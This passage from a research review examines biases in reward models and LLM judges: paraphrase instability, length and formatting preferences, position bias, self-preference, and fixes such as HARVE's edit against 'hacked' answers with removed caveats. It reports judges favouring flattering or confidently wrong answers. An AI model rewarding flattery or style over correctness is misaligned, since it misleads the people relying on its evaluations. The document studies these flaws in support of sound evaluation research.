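Lee and colleagues' comparison on RM-Bench, described earlier, provides evidence on layout and length. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style instead of the correct one, accuracy fell by 25 points for the scalar model and 10 for the trained reasoning judge. The untrained judge also reasoned before its verdict, but its accuracy fell by 20 points, so the trained judge's smaller drop came mostly from training and not from reasoning alone.

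*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) provides similar evidence from robotics. It uses vision-language models to reward a robot for following an instruction, then rewords the instruction while keeping the robot's behaviour the same. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.1 more accurate and more consistent across the rewordings, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse on both measures. These results may not carry over from judging a robot's movements to judging text, but they are a reason to test a judge's stability with reasoning both on and off.

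### Training a model to give paraphrases the same score

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a scalar model more stable. They trained it on HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers with human scores, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase each answer. Their loss has two terms:

loss = (r(answer) − human score)² + α × (r(answer) − r(paraphrase))²

The first term pulls the reward towards the human score. The second, called a *regulariser*, penalises any difference between the rewards for an answer and its paraphrase. The paper sets α to 10.

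For example, suppose the human score is 3, and the model scores the answer 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.2. The loss is 0.04 + 10 × 1, or 10.04. If the model scored both 2.7, the loss would be only 0.09, even though 2.7 is further from the human score than 3.2. The training can therefore make scores slightly less accurate in order to make them more consistent. With too much weight on consistency, it would favour a model that gave every answer the same reward.

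The results show both the benefit and the cost:

| RewardBench section | Original items, standard model | Original items, regularised | Altered items, standard model | Altered items, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, the drop in accuracy caused by the changes fell from 16.6 points to 8.7, which Wu and colleagues describe as a reduction of roughly half. But more than half of that reduction came from the model losing 4.2 points on the original items, while it gained 3.6 on the altered ones. On safety, the model became worse on both sets of items, and the drop shrank only because it lost more accuracy on the original ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 has no examples specifically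 about safety.

The regulariser helped with changes the model had never seen in training. On Chat Hard, the average drop from changes other than paraphrasing fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. Oddly, the drop from paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points. Adding the paraphrases to the training data, each with the original's human score, helped less, leaving a drop of 12.9 points on Chat Hard.

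The regularised reward model, which was more stable, was also better at choosing answers. Wu and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt and took the one each reward model scored highest. A separate LLM judge preferred the regularised model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons. The advantage remained among pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens, so a bias towards longer answers can't fully explain it.

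### Teaching the model what should matter

A paraphrase can accidentally make an answer better or worse, and it changes only some of the surface features that a model might exploit. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the features that should affect the score. Its method, Crome, asks a language model to list qualities that matter for each question, such as accuracy or relevance, and then creates two kinds of training pair.

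One kind of training pair teaches the reward model to detect a real difference. The language model rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse while changing as little else as possible. In the ocean animals example, it might change "Dolphin and shark" to "Dolphin and eagle", and the reward model learns to prefer the original.

The other kind teaches it to ignore irrelevant differences. Crome puts two existing answers under an unrelated question, such as how to reset a router, and labels them a tie. "Dolphin and shark" is no longer better than "Dolphin and eagle", because neither helps with a router. If the reward model still prefers one, its preference must rest on something other than how well the answer serves the question. With d as the difference between the two rewards, the loss for these pairs is

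loss = −½ [log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Nobody has to list the misleading features in advance, which is a practical advantage over methods aimed only at length or formatting.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on their own reproduction of reWordBench, because the original had not been released. In one experiment they trained models that compare two answers, starting from Gemma-2-9B-IT and using another open model to create the pairs:

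| Training | RewardBench | Altered items |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6% | 60.0% |
| RRM, an earlier data-augmentation method | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% |

Unlike the regulariser, Crome also raised accuracy on the original items, which accounts for much of its gain on the altered ones. The gap between original and altered accuracy shrank only from 20.6 points to 17.3, and RRM had already reduced it to 17.9. Crome seems to improve the model's general ability to judge answers more than its stability. In one variant of the tie pairs, the language model rewrites the worse answer until its content matches the better one's. This variant did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

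### Length, lists and confident language

Measuring a preference for length is hard because a longer answer may really be better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared models with people on the same pairs of answers. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. It then rewrote the result to remove the feature, and the study compared the two rewritten versions so that both carried the marks of machine rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

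The study covers four scalar models, all trained on the same Skywork data, and three prompted LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. A coin toss would disagree on 50%. Some disagreement is inevitable when two answers are this similar, but the two kinds of scorer also erred in different places:

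- The scalar models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness, which is worse than tossing a coin. They came closest to human judgment on lists, with about 15% disagreement, because people liked the lists too.
- The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the answer that flattered the user in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The scalar models' preference for flattery was similar to the human one.

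The difference between the scalar models and the commercial judges may come from their training data rather than their designs, since the scalar models share a dataset that the judges did not necessarily learn from. When only one of two answers in that dataset used a list, annotators chose the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained reward models on additional pairs in which the exaggerated answer was rejected. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench accuracy stayed about the same.

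*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which tests 11 generative judges and seven scalar models for 12 biases under one protocol. One bias is a preference for confident language, as when a judge must choose between "0.9 is greater than 0.11" and "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." Other examples make the wrong answer longer, cite an invented authority or put the false claim in bold. The benchmark counts an error as bias only if the judge chose correctly before the change, so a judge that simply can't compare decimals isn't counted as swayed by confidence. Zhou and colleagues found substantial biases in both generative and scalar models, with large differences between individual models.

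Recent measurements of length bias in LLM judges disagree. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between length and verdict in all 21 of their judges, using a single prompt and with built-in reasoning turned off. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares each judge's preference for longer answers with that of people. It puts GPT-4o-mini 11.3 points and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points above the human level, and two small models about two points below it. Norman and colleagues had also tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and found almost no bias in either. The difference in method or in languages could explain this, so a developer can't tell from either result whether length is a problem for a particular judge.

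A preference for length matters less if it rarely changes which answer wins. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) estimates how accurate five reward models would be if both answers had the same length. On a test of moral judgment, all five tended to score longer answers higher, but correcting for length changed their accuracy by at most three points. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports signs of overcorrection in reward models trained to have no length bias.

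*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by comparing an answer with a padded version and, in other pairs, with a truncated one. A judge that favours length picks the longer text in both cases, while a judge that favours quality picks the original answer. The paper's first formatting tests always put the Markdown answer first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have appeared to favour Markdown. The researchers later added pairs in the opposite order to correct this.

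Scalar models don't have that problem with order, but they respond to the same kinds of formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that can affect a reward. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 real pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown. Such a test measures how strongly a scorer follows style when style is misleading, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, because it leaves out every pair in which people preferred the longer answer.

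### Worse answers that look just as good

A scorer could pass every stability test by giving all answers the same reward. It also has to give a lower reward when an answer gets worse but looks the same. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, which tests this with 1,203 pairs of good and "hacked" answers. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance, and the rest come from RewardBench's hard chat questions.

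For the professional questions, two attorneys wrote or revised the good answers. GPT-5-mini then introduced one flaw into each, such as inventing an authority, skipping a step in the argument or removing a necessary caveat. Law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed answers are on average 1.01 times as long as the good ones, so length can't explain a preference for them.

Eight scalar models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs on average, but their scores varied widely by flaw. When the flaw was a removed caveat, the best model preferred the good answer 77% of the time, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B 40%, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B only 21%. These scores come from 70 pairs, so a model that was guessing could have scored 40% by chance, but 21% is too low for guessing to explain. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had apparently learned to prefer an unqualified legal claim to one that stated its limits.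 Liu and colleagues did not test LLM judges, so these figures don't show whether scalar models or LLM judges are better at noticing a missing caveat.

They repaired the models by editing only the linear layer that computes the reward, without any further training. HARVE takes about 20 training pairs for each of a model's three or four weakest professional categories, and keeps those where the model preferred the flawed answer. It averages the change in the hidden vector from the good answer to the flawed one, and scales this average to length 1. Call the result v, and the reward layer's weights w. For a single category, the edit is

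new w = w − α (w · v) v

The dot product w · v measures how much the reward rises in the direction of the flaw. With several categories, HARVE removes the part of w that lies in the span of their directions.

To see what this does, suppose the hidden vector has two entries, correctness and confidence, with weights 0.5 and 1. A careful answer has the vector (1, 1) and scores 1.5. The version without its caveat is less correct but more confident, with the vector (0.4, 1.8), and scores 2. The difference between the vectors is v = (−0.6, 0.8), and w · v is 0.5:

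| α | New weights | Careful answer | Answer without caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.25 | 0.875 and 0.5 | 1.375 | 1.25 |

At α = 1 the model has no preference between the two answers, and it prefers the careful one only when α is larger. This is consistent with the values Liu and colleagues chose for the eight models, which were all between 1.1 and 2.5.

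The models' average accuracy on the targeted categories rose from 62% to 86%. The paper's text gives the gain as 21.1 points, but its individual results imply 24. Fine-tuning on a mixture of ordinary preference data and the same benchmark pairs reached only about 70%. On the other categories, accuracy rose for five models and fell for three, by at most two points.

The edit also affected formatting bias. On RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, seven of the eight models originally chose correctly only 17% to 33% of the time. After the edit, GRM's score rose from 32% to 64% on these comparisons but fell from 36% to 29% on the hard mathematics comparisons. Across all subjects, the eight models gained about five points on average, though much of that came from RM-Mistral-7B, which gained 21 points. Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench results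 when choosing α, so these gains may be somewhat inflated.

A general bias toward polished writing does not fully explain the flaws. Liu and colleagues estimated a direction for style by comparing long good answers with short ones. Removing that direction alone left average accuracy on the targeted categories almost unchanged, whereas removing the full directions raised it by about 17 points. The repair requires access to the hidden vectors and a separate reward layer, so it can't be applied in this form to an LLM judge. Liu and colleagues also did not train a policy against the edited models, and doing so might expose other flaws that the 20 pairs per category did not include.

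## How much does the order of two answers change the verdict?

Order makes no difference to a scalar reward model, because it scores each answer separately. A pairwise judge reads both answers in one prompt, so their order can affect its verdict. In tests from 2026, swapping the two answers changed judges' verdicts on 2% to almost 80% of pairs, depending on the judge and the material.

In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues) and *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (Peiyi Wang and colleagues) drew attention to this *position bias*. The bias can distort a benchmark as well as a single verdict. Norman and colleagues point out that a standard way of loading RewardBench for LLM judges puts the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%. They randomised the order instead.

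### Two measures that can disagree

Researchers usually show the judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and calculate one of two numbers. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers a different answer after the swap. The *first-slot deviation* is how far the first slot's share of wins is from 50%.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders and may not declare a tie. It chooses the same answer both times on 80 pairs, whichever answer comes first on 12, and whichever comes second on 8, so the flip rate is 20%. It chooses the first slot once on each of the 80 consistent pairs and twice on each of the 12, or in 104 of 200 judgments (52%). The deviation from an even split is only 0.02. If the judge had chosen the first slot both times on all 20 inconsistent pairs, the flip rate would still be 20%, but the deviation would be 0.10.

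In general, let f be the share of pairs on which the first slot wins both times, and s the share on which the second slot does:

flip rate = f + s

deviation = |f − s| / 2

The flip rate counts every contradiction, including random ones. A judge that tossed a coin each time would flip on half of all pairs without favouring either slot. The deviation measures only a preference for one slot, so it misses contradictions that cancel out.

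### How a preference for one slot changes a verdict

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, treat position bias as a fixed bonus for one slot. They add it to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B. In outline,

log-odds with A first = advantage of A + bonus

log-odds with A second = advantage of A − bonus

The advantage is the judge's preference apart from the effect of order, and it need not match the answers' merit. Suppose A's advantage is 0.4 and the bonus for the first slot is 0.8. With A first, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which the sigmoid function converts to a 77% chance. With A second, they are 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which gives a 40% chance. The judge is therefore more likely to choose whichever answer comes first.

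The average of the two log-odds is the advantage, 0.4, and half their difference is the bonus, 0.8. One order alone isn't enough to separate them, because log-odds of 1.2 could also come from an advantage of 1.2 and no bonus. Averaging the probabilities instead of the log-odds gives 58.5%, slightly less than the 59.9% that corresponds to an advantage of 0.4.

The same bonus has less effect when the judge sees a larger difference between the answers:

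| Advantage of A | Chance of preferring A when it comes first | When it comes second | More likely verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | A, then B |
| 0.4 | 77% | 40% | A, then B |
| 2 | 94% | 77% | A both times |

A judge that always gives its more likely verdict contradicts itself only when the advantage is smaller than the bonus.

### How large is the effect in current judges?

Norman and colleagues measured the deviation for all 21 of their judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers with verdicts from human experts. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They also measured flip rates for 17 of the judges, on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench:

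| Judge | Deviation, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 judges | | 9.9% | 17.3% |

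MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B flip about equally often on MT-Bench, but their deviations differ almost tenfold. Random variation explains part of this. When MiniMax M2.7 judged the same items several times, about 6% of its verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the item. Two runs with nothing changed would therefore disagree on roughly 11% of pairs, which could account for more than half of its flips. For Qwen 3 8B, only 0.5% of verdicts differed from the majority, so nearly all of its flips must come from the order.

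The flip rates are safer evidence here than the deviations. If a judge always has to choose a winner, the deviation can't exceed half the flip rate, but it does for nine of the 17 judges. The likely reason is that MT-Bench allows ties. A judge with no preference for either slot that declares a tie 10% of the time would pick the first slot 45% of the time. If ties count as the first slot not winning, the deviation would be 0.05 without any position bias.

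The large gap between the deviations of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) may come partly from their reasoning settings, since Pro had a budget of 128 reasoning tokens and Flash had none.

Answers in MT-Bench average only about 190 tokens. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on much longer texts, including creative writing (about 3,500 tokens) and medical reviews (about 4,800). GPT-5.2 chose the same position after the two answers were swapped on 55.6% of the medical pairs and 46.0% of the writing pairs, while Kimi K2.6 did so on 23.3% and 10.6%.

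A judge that guessed at random would contradict itself on 50% of pairs when the order was swapped, and GPT-5.2's result on the medical reviews is close to that. With the same simple prompt, none of the eight judge configurations agreed with the experts on more than 57% of those pairs, and GPT-5.2 agreed on only 41%. Its contradictions there may reflect an inability to tell the reviews apart more than a strong preference for one slot. GPT-4o-mini chose the same slot twice on 78.7% of the writing pairs, which is far too often for guessing to explain.

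More consistent judges weren't always more accurate. Kimi K2.6 was the most consistent judge of creative writing, but its verdicts matched the human preference on only 55.9% of pairs. Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on gave inconsistent verdicts twice as often but matched the human preference on 63.9%.

Zhang and colleagues asked models to compare pairs of news summaries from the SummEval dataset and answer with a single letter, with no analysis. They showed each pair in both orders. Out of 1,000 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 and whichever came first both times on one. GPT-4o-mini chose the second both times on 273 pairs and the first on 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, at 68 and 38.

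BayesJudge estimates the size of each judge's bonus from such counts. The estimates imply that, if forced to choose between two equally good summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 would pick the first one about 1% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 45%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's figure is not clearly different from 50%.

### Why do results vary so much by task?

The same judge can look stable in one test and very unstable in another. The table below shows how often swapping the answers led to a contradiction:

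| Judge | Chat (MT-Bench) | Difficult questions (JudgeBench) | News summaries | Medical reviews | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 30.0% | 48.9% | 78.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 79.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Not tested | Not tested | 10.6% | 45.6% | 62.0% |

The first two columns come from Norman and colleagues, the third from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two from Chen and colleagues. Norman and colleagues count any change of verdict, while the other two count only pairs where the judge chose the same slot in both orders. The prompts also differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to answer with only a letter when judging the summaries, whereas Norman and colleagues' judges also gave written reasoning. That difference may explain some of the jump from 12.3% to 79.5%, but nobody has tested the same judge on the same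 summaries with both prompts.

Turning on reasoning does not reliably reduce contradictions, though. When Chen and colleagues did so for Qwen3-32B, its contradiction rate rose from 16.0% to 21.3% on creative writing and from 21.1% to 37.8% on medical reviews. Length doesn't fully explain the high rates on long texts, since accuracy did not fall steadily with length in either set.

A better explanation is that some tasks contain more pairs of answers that are hard for the judge to tell apart. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* by collecting two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers were more alike in quality. Researchers who compared a sample of the pairs took 7.3 minutes per easy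 pair and 10.4 minutes per hard pair.

All 13 general-purpose judges were less consistent on the hard set, with roughly three times as many contradictions. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep the same preference on nearly a quarter of the hard pairs. Because each pair was judged only once in each order, the measure mixes order effects with random variation, but close pairs should increase both. People also contradicted themselves, on up to 33% of pairs in complex tasks.

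How close two answers seem in quality depends on the judge as well as the answers. On JudgeBench, where one answer is always wrong, a judge that can solve the problem should see a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose the correct answer on about 96% of pairs, flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly on 68%, and its flip rate was three times as high on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. It presumably could not tell which answer was right on many of these pairs, so their order could determine its verdict.

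### Scoring one answer at a time

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, so the order of two answers can't affect its verdict. But it often chooses the score from a list of options, each with a description, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges favour some positions in such a list over others.

They gave six open-weight judges a rubric with five score options and presented it in ten different orders. Five were rotations of the usual order (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and five were rotations of the reverse. Each score appeared exactly twice in each place, so a judge with no position bias would choose each place 20% of the time, whatever scores the answers deserved. The results on SummEval include large biases in both directions:

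| Judge | First option chosen | Last option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |

Bias from rubric order is in one respect milder than bias from the order of two answers, because a developer normally uses the same rubric order for every answer, so no answer gains an advantage from its own position. Rubric order can still change the ranking by raising one answer's score and not another's. Xu and colleagues found that rubric order alone changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. The order of the criteria also mattered when one prompt asked for several scores, such as coherence and relevance.

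Averaging the scores from several random rubric orders reduces the problem. Compared with asking ten times in the usual order, averaging over ten balanced orders improved the correlation with human ratings in eight of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never clearly lowered it. The improvements were mainly for judges with a strong bias. Scoring each answer in three orders gave about two thirds of the benefit of ten. Scalar reward models don't have this problem because they compute a score without reading a list of options.

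### What do the repairs cost?

The simplest way to correct for order effects in a pairwise judge is to present each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. Six answers to one prompt form 15 pairs and require 30 judgments, compared with six scores from a scalar model. The developer also has to decide what to do when the two verdicts disagree. Counting disagreements as ties is fair to both answers but leaves those pairs without a verdict. For GPT-5.2 on the medical reviews, that would be more than half of the pairs.

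Averaging the log-odds would keep more information, because it can still show a slight preference when the two verdicts disagree. But it requires the probabilities of the verdict tokens, which most providers in Norman and colleagues' study did not expose. With a reasoning judge, the verdict letter is also nearly certain once the analysis has reached a conclusion, so its probability is a poor measure of how close the decision was. To estimate that, the developer would have to sample several analyses in each order and count the verdicts, which takes much more compute.

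Randomising the order of the two answers requires no extra computation. It prevents one system from benefiting from its position every time, but any single verdict can still depend on the order used.

A developer can correct for the bonus statistically by estimating it from a sample of pairs judged in both orders and then subtracting it. In the example above, subtracting a bonus of 0.8 turns a one-order result of 1.2 into 0.4 without judging that pair in the other order. This works only if the bonus is about the same for every pair. BayesJudge assumes one constant per judge, but the large differences between tasks suggest that a constant estimated on chat answers could be badly wrong for summaries.

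BayesJudge combines verdicts in both orders with human labels, so it still requires judging each pair twice. On SummEval, including the position bonus raised the probability that the model gave to held-out judgments by about 14%. The gain was about 70% on synthetic data where one of the two judges had a strong bias by design. If a judge outputs only a letter and picks the second slot in both orders, its verdicts are equally compatible with either answer being better, so subtracting the bonus can't show which one it preferred. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot both times on 794 pairs of summaries.

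Training can reduce the bias itself. In J1, Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded some versions of their judge only if the verdict was correct in both orders. If A is the correct answer, the earlier example judge, with an advantage of 0.4 and a bonus of 0.8, is correct 77% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, an average of 58.5%. Removing the bonus would raise this to only 59.9%, so rewarding single verdicts does little to discourage the bias. If the reward requires both verdicts to be correct, the judge earns it 31% of the time with the bonus (0.77 × 0.40) and 36% without it, which makes the gain from removing the bias more than three times as large.

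This approach needs two judgments per pair during training but only one afterwards. It also needs pairs with known labels, and a judge trained to be consistent on one kind of material may still be inconsistent on another. Better consistency may explain part of J1's lead over EvalPlanner on JudgeBench, which penalises contradictory verdicts.

Feng and colleagues tried simpler changes at the time of judging. Asking a judge to write its own criteria first reduced contradictions by 16.1%, which would bring a rate of 25% down to about 21%. Using a panel of several judges helped by up to 15%, and more reasoning helped only slightly.

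### Do contradictions on close pairs matter?

One argument for tolerating position bias is that it mostly affects pairs of almost equally good answers, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. When the aim is to rank whole systems, verdicts that change with the order can also cancel out.

Suppose system X gives the better answer on 60% of prompts and system Y on 40%. The judge contradicts itself on 30% of pairs when the order is swapped and is correct on the rest, and X is better on 60% of those remaining pairs too. If each contradiction counts as half a win for both systems, X's win rate is 0.15 + 0.42, or 57%. X still leads, but the developer would need about 1.4 times as many prompts to be equally sure of the difference. That may be acceptable for a leaderboard with many prompts.

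The argument holds only if the order is balanced. If X always came second and the judge favoured the first slot, close pairs would tend to go to Y, and more prompts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Balancing helps less when a developer has to choose between individual answers. In reinforcement learning, or when picking the best of several samples, the answers usually come from one model and are often similar in quality. Feng and colleagues built their hard set to imitate this situation, and the judges contradicted themselves most on that set.

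The argument also holds only if the answers a judge can't reliably tell apart are close in quality. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and each of those pairs had one right answer and one wrong one.

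## Do judges favour their own answers?

LLM judges often wrongly choose their own answers, but most of these errors have little to do with who wrote the answer. A judge that couldn't solve a problem tends to accept other models' wrong solutions almost as readily as its own. Correcting for this leaves about a tenth of the measured self-preference on average, though individual judges range from clearly favouring their own answers to clearly favouring other models' answers. There is firmer evidence that judges favour answers from their own model family and give higher scores to work that the prompt describes as theirs.

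### The original claim

In their 2023 paper on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues described a "self-enhancement bias", in which judges rate their own answers too highly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested judges on news summaries and reported that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text.

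Early measurements compared how often a judge chose its own answers with how often it chose other models' answers. These comparisons don't separate bias from accuracy, because a strong model that always prefers its own answer to a weak model's may be right. Researchers can remove this confound by checking each verdict against a trusted one. Even then, a judge that wrongly prefers its own answer may not be favouring itself. If it got the question wrong, it may be unable to see the mistake, and it might accept the same mistake from anyone.

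### Subtracting a trusted verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, dealt with the first confound. They treat self-preference as a bonus that the judge adds to its own answer:

chance of choosing its own answer = sigmoid(quality gap + bonus)

DBG score = average of [sigmoid(quality gap + bonus) − sigmoid(quality gap)]

DBG stands for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. It is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) give them. On 100 pairs that people also labelled, the three models' combined verdict agreed with the human one 74% of the time.

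The correction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 52.3% of pairs, but the gold judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, which means it slightly undervalued its own answers. Llama preferred Qwen's answers in only 50.0% of the same pairs, so without the gold judgments, the difference between the two models would look like mild self-preference by at least one of them.

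Small models had much higher DBG scores than large ones. Against the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models have less self-preference. However, a judge with no self-preference can also get a high score. If the gold judges give a weak model's answers a win rate of 8%, and the weak model picks winners at random, it chooses its own answers 50% of the time. Its DBG score is then 42 points, almost the same as the smallest Qwen model's.

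The score is also hard to compare between models because, as with position bias, the same bonus for a judge's own answers has less effect when the quality gap is large. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 0.6 points, but the gold judges already preferred its answers in 92.4% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose answers won about half the time, scored 4.8 points. QwQ-32B could give its own answers an equally large bonus and still score lower.

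### Comparing one wrong answer with another

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, addressed the second confound with what they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They take questions on which the judge's own answer is wrong, or worse than a reference model's answer. The judge compares its answer with the reference answer, and then compares another model's inferior answer with the same reference answer. If its errors come only from the difficulty of the question, it should vote for both inferior answers equally often:

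self-preference = average of [P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)]

Here is an example with four questions and invented numbers:

| Question (invented) | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
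| Average | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

In this example, the judge favours its own wrong answers in 55% of the votes in the first column, compared with a baseline of 50%. The 5-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be chance.

Roytburg and colleagues reran the methods of four earlier studies, including the summarisation experiments by Panickssery and colleagues and the DBG comparisons. Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, leaving 10.4%. (The paper's abstract attaches the 89.6% to something else, but the body and conclusion support this reading.) About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The average covers very different judges:

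| Judge | Task | Votes for own inferior answer | Left after subtracting the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
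| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

As suspected, the smallest Qwen model chose almost at random, whoever had written the inferior answer (first row). The relation between size and bias also reverses. On MMLU, corrected self-preference in the Qwen2.5 models rises steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. In the last two rows, which use the set-up that made self-recognition well known, GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than its own. These results rest on only 59 and 104 examples.

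One objection to the large Qwen results is that a capable judge may be confidently wrong. If it wrongly rates C as correct, it will choose its own answer C over another model's wrong answer B, even if it has no preference for its own work. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. On open-ended tasks the matching is looser, because two summaries can both lose to a reference summary while one is much worse than the other.

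### Judging without the author's wording

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each make 30 selections of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style, so that no judge could recognise its own phrasing. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. The models' tastes still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which one had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

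Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. To separate these effects, Chae and colleagues fitted the model

score = constant + self effect + judge effect + selector effect + selection effect

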